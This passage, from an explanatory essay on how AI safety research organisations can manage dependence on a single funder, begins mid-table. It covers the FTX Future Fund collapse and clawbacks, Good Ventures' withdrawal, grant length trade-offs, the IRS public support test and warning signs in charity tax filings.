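| Reserves of $2 million instead of $1 million | 15 |
| Foundation supplies 20% instead of 40% | 15 |
| 12 months' notice | 19.5 |
| 12 months' notice and a final grant of $800,000 | 25.5 |

Giving advance notice is the cheapest of these options for the foundation, which has to make the decision at some point anyway. Doubling the reserves means raising $1 million and not spending it, which few donors like to fund.

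A longer grant mostly postpones the problem. Researchers with six months left on a three-year grant are as exposed as those with six months left on an annual one. With a rolling three-year grant, the funder decides each year whether to add another year at the end, so if it declines, the group still has two years of funding left. A group with several funders can also ask them to end their grants on different dates.

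Having more funders helps only if they decide separately. Five donors might all withdraw at the same time if they follow the same adviser or hold their wealth in the same AI developer's shares.

### The FTX Future Fund

Notice periods don't help if the funder goes bankrupt. The Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. It had made grants worth around $100 million by the time FTX collapsed in November. Its staff resigned and wrote that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments (Fortune, 2022).

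Months after FTX collapsed, some Future Fund grantees still had no money, while others had been paid but feared having to return the money (The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*). Open Philanthropy wrote that the collapse had left a "sizable funding gap" in fields including AI risk. It was poorly placed to fill the gap because its available assets had fallen by half over the same couple of years before recovering half of the loss.

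American bankruptcy law can let creditors recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it failed, even from recipients who knew nothing about any fraud. The Future Fund was nine months old when FTX failed, so all its grants fell within that period. FTX's lawyers pursued the largest donations first and expected the smallest to cost more to recover than they were worth. *FTX examiner report* quotes the examiner's findings that the lawyers collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing.

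Effective Ventures, which housed many of the effective altruism movement's projects, agreed to repay about $26.8 million (Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*). It announced the settlement in *EV updates*, where it also said it would spin off those projects.

GiveWell, which recommends charities, had to repay FTX money that it had already given away. It had received $1.5 million through another nonprofit and passed it on to its top charities in May 2022. FTX's estate asked GiveWell and the other nonprofit to repay half each, minus their legal and administrative costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds so that the estate would not pursue the charities. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, had smaller reserves. By its own account, it had spent or committed nearly all of its roughly $4 million from FTX before the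 collapse, and the estate rejected its first settlement offer.

A grant paid in advance protects a researcher from a broken promise, but the researcher may still face a claim for repayment. A group with a large gift from a new fortune could leave some of it unspent for two years, though a small team would find that hard. Money from Anthropic's employees should be safer from such claims. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned shares even if the whole AI industry collapsed. But a pledge of shares can still lose most of its value before the donor pays it.

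### Good Ventures' withdrawal

Good Ventures, the foundation that financed most of Open Philanthropy's grants, left several fields in a more orderly way. In June 2024 it announced that it would drop "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, not enter new ones for the time being. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures had already told the grantees who were immediately affected. It apologised to them and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It explained that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many causes, and that they, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

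The loss was much larger for some recipients. Wild Animal Initiative, which supports research on the welfare of wild animals, had been getting about $2 million a year, roughly half its budget. Its existing grant ran until June 2026, so it had two years to adjust. Another foundation, The Navigation Fund, then planned to give it about $1 million for the rest of 2026, enough to cover three months of its spending. The organization expected to keep most or all of its staff and cut its grants to academics by 50% to 80%, so the loss would have fallen most heavily on researchers who may never have dealt with Good Ventures.

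Other recipients got a final payment. Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program* (2024) records an "exit grant" of $200,000. Open Philanthropy had also made an exit grant a year earlier, before the announcement. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) lists $2.59 million for LessWrong and new projects, and a $370,000 exit grant for Lightcone's other work.

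Lightcone later lost its remaining support too. In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Pollock quotes Lightcone's account of losing two of its three biggest funders. Lightcone believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. If so, a grantee can satisfy the people who assess its work and still lose its grant, because someone else owns the money. Anyone funded through an adviser should ask who can overrule that adviser.

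Neither foundation published a list of the sub-causes it was dropping, as *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* points out. This made it harder for other donors to see where they were needed. It also led commenters in the same discussion to disagree about whether Open Philanthropy would still fund right-leaning policy work in the United States. One side pointed to the lack of recent grants, while the other flatly denied it or cited older ones. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to research on whether AI systems could have moral status, a field it had declined to enter in 2024, and to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. There had evidently been some restriction on that policy work, but outsiders still can't tell how strict it was.

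To spare grantees embarrassment, a foundation may choose not to name those it is dropping, but it can still list the subjects it will stop funding. It should not attach a ban on criticism to a final grant, because a group about to lose half its budget is in no position to refuse that condition.

Both foundations said they wanted other donors to share the work. Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), he wrote that Open Philanthropy made a major change of direction in 2024 by turning to donors beyond Good Ventures. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, has since said that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, according to the Associated Press report on WFTV.

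### Unrestricted gifts, caps and endowments

The best-known evidence on large unrestricted gifts concerns the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, who usually gives a nonprofit one large sum to spend as it likes. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which studies foundations, surveyed several hundred recipients over three years and interviewed some of their leaders. The typical gift was about $5 million, far more than most foundations give at once. Most leaders said the gift had strengthened their organization's finances. Few recipients reported the financial "cliff" that critics had predicted for when the money ran out.

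Those findings are encouraging but limited. Scott's advisers picked organisations they already thought were well run, the recipients judged their own success, and the studies had no comparison group of similar charities she had turned down. The studies also didn't measure whether recipients became more willing to criticise powerful people. Recipients might well have, since those who don't expect a second gift have little reason to please the donor. Grantees of a foundation that makes unrestricted grants every two years have more reason to please it, because they could lose the next grant.

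A funder can also cap its share of a grantee's budget. This pushes the grantee to find other donors, but a strict cap could do more harm than the dependence itself. Epoch AI's listed donors apart from Coefficient Giving gave about $2 million, so a 50% cap would have cut Coefficient's $47.8 million to about the same amount. It would make more sense to lower the cap gradually, or to offer extra money for every dollar the grantee raises elsewhere.

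A group with an endowment invests a large gift and lives on the returns, so it no longer needs further grants. At a spending rate of 4% a year, the group in the example would need a $40 million endowment to replace the $1.6 million it receives each year from its funder, which is equivalent to 25 years of grants at once. Few funders will give that much and also give up their influence, and a group that no longer needs anyone's approval may carry on long after its work has stopped being useful.

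An endowment may also fail to free funders from blame. Dustin Moskovitz once proposed endowing a separate grantmaker, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible for its grants. People in San Francisco had already blamed him for supporting a district attorney because he had funded unrelated work by a group that later backed the man.

### The case for short grants

A funder that renews grants every year can stop paying for work that is going badly. Suppose a foundation gives ten groups $1 million a year each, and two of them have clearly failed after one year. With annual grants, it saves the $4 million it would have given those two over the next two years. The other eight receive $24 million over three years. If the insecurity of annual renewal makes their work more than a sixth less useful, the foundation would have done better to make three-year grants.

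Because of the insecurity, directors spend weeks on applications, good staff leave for more secure jobs, and researchers may soften a finding. Nobody seems to have measured these effects in AI safety, and it doesn't sound impossible that they make groups a sixth less useful. But whether annual grants are better depends on the failure rate. If five of the ten groups fail, annual grants save $10 million, and the insecurity would have to make the other five two-thirds less useful to cancel out the saving. This favours a short first grant for a new team and longer ones once it has done some good work.

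Short grants also protect the funder's other grantees. A foundation that has promised all its money for three years may have to break some of those promises if its assets fall by half, as Open Philanthropy's did. AI also changes quickly, so the best project of 2026 may no longer be useful by 2028.

These are good arguments for being able to stop a grant, but they don't justify stopping it without notice or because the funder dislikes a finding. A funder can write down in advance what would count as failure, such as a team losing its lead researcher and publishing nothing. Someone other than the grant officer can then decide whether that has happened.

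### The public support test

American tax law also penalises charities that rely on one private donor. A charity must show broad public support or become a private foundation, unless it qualifies in another way, for instance as a school or hospital. Private foundations face excise taxes that do not apply to public charities, according to IRS (2008), a notice from the American tax authority.

The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025) set out the test that a research group funded by donations would normally use. At least a third of the group's support over five years must come from governments, the general public and other public charities. A gift from an individual, a company or a private foundation counts towards that third only up to 2% of the group's total support, though the whole gift counts in the total. Close relatives, and companies they control, count as one donor.

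Suppose a charity receives $50 million over five years. One private foundation gives $35 million, and the other $15 million comes from donors who each give less than $1 million.

- Public support from the foundation: 2% × $50 million = $1 million
- Public support from everyone else: $15 million
- Share of the total: $16 million ÷ $50 million = 32%

The charity just misses the required 33⅓%. It would have passed if small donors had given about $1 million more, or if it had turned down about $2.1 million of the foundation's money.

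A charity that falls short of one-third public support can still qualify as a public charity if it has at least 10% and the "facts and circumstances" show that the public supports it. The IRS looks at whether the charity continually seeks donations from the public and whether its board represents the public's broad interests. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* discusses a charity with 15% public support, so one with 32% should have a reasonable chance. A charity that reached one-third in the previous year also keeps its status for the current year.

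The charity may also be able to leave out an "unusual grant", a large and unexpected gift from a disinterested donor attracted by the charity's public support. Grants from a foundation that gives every year would be unlikely to qualify. If the $35 million qualified, the total would fall to $15 million and the 2% limit to $300,000, so some of the smaller gifts would no longer count in full.

The 2% limit doesn't apply to money from a public charity that passes this test, because that charity's money has already come, at least partly, from a broad public. If such a charity had given the $35 million, all of it would have counted, and the result would have been 100%. According to IRS (1999), a similar test for charities that earn fees is meant to keep them "responsive to the general public rather than to a limited number of donors". Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025) explains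 that the limit applies again if the original donor earmarked the money for the recipient, to stop donors from using a public charity as a conduit.

Gifts from donor-advised funds are less clear-cut, because the donor only recommends a recipient. Charities have generally counted them in full, though the IRS said in 2017 that it was considering treating them as gifts from the donor.

The test is therefore a weak check on dependence. A charity could get about 68% of its support from one private foundation and still pass the main test, or 92% and still pass the fallback. The calculation also leaves out fees for work that furthers the charity's mission, unless they make up almost all of its support. An evaluator could get half its income from a developer's contracts without changing the percentage. Donated services and the free use of a company's offices or equipment don't count either, and free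 tokens probably don't as well.

### Warning signs in accounts and tax filings

Most American charities publish their tax returns, and many also publish audited accounts. Several entries in these documents can suggest dependence on one funder, though each has an innocent explanation.

| What the documents record | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| On Schedule A, gifts above the 2% limit make up most of total support | One private donor dominates | Several independent foundations each gave a lot |
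| Public support falls every year, or the charity uses the fallback test | Smaller donors are leaving | One donor has increased its gift |
| Income jumps, then spending exceeds it for two years | A large grant is about to end | The charity recorded a three-year grant all at once, as the accounting rules require |
| Unrestricted reserves would cover less than six months | The charity couldn't survive a refusal | It has a written commitment for several more years |
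| The charity writes off a donor's pledge | A funder has broken a promise | The donor was small |

The example charity would report on Schedule A that $34 million of its $50 million was above the limit. If three foundations had together given the $35 million, the figure would be $32 million, so an outsider can't tell from this entry alone whether the charity has one dominant donor or three large ones. Charities leave their donors' names out of the public part of the form. But private foundations have to list their grants in their own returns, so an outsider can search the likely funders' filings for the charity's name. The funder's website may also label the latest award an exit grant.

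A group can report high public support and still depend on one funder. One that gets all its money from a single public charity could report 100% and still close if that charity stopped funding it.

The filings also come late, sometimes almost two years after the money arrived. A charity doesn't have to report its percentage in its first five tax years, which exempts many AI safety organisations. METR became independent in 2023, so it may not have to report it until its return for 2028. Until a group has to report, outsiders can ask it what share of its budget comes from its largest funder and when that funder's current grant ends.
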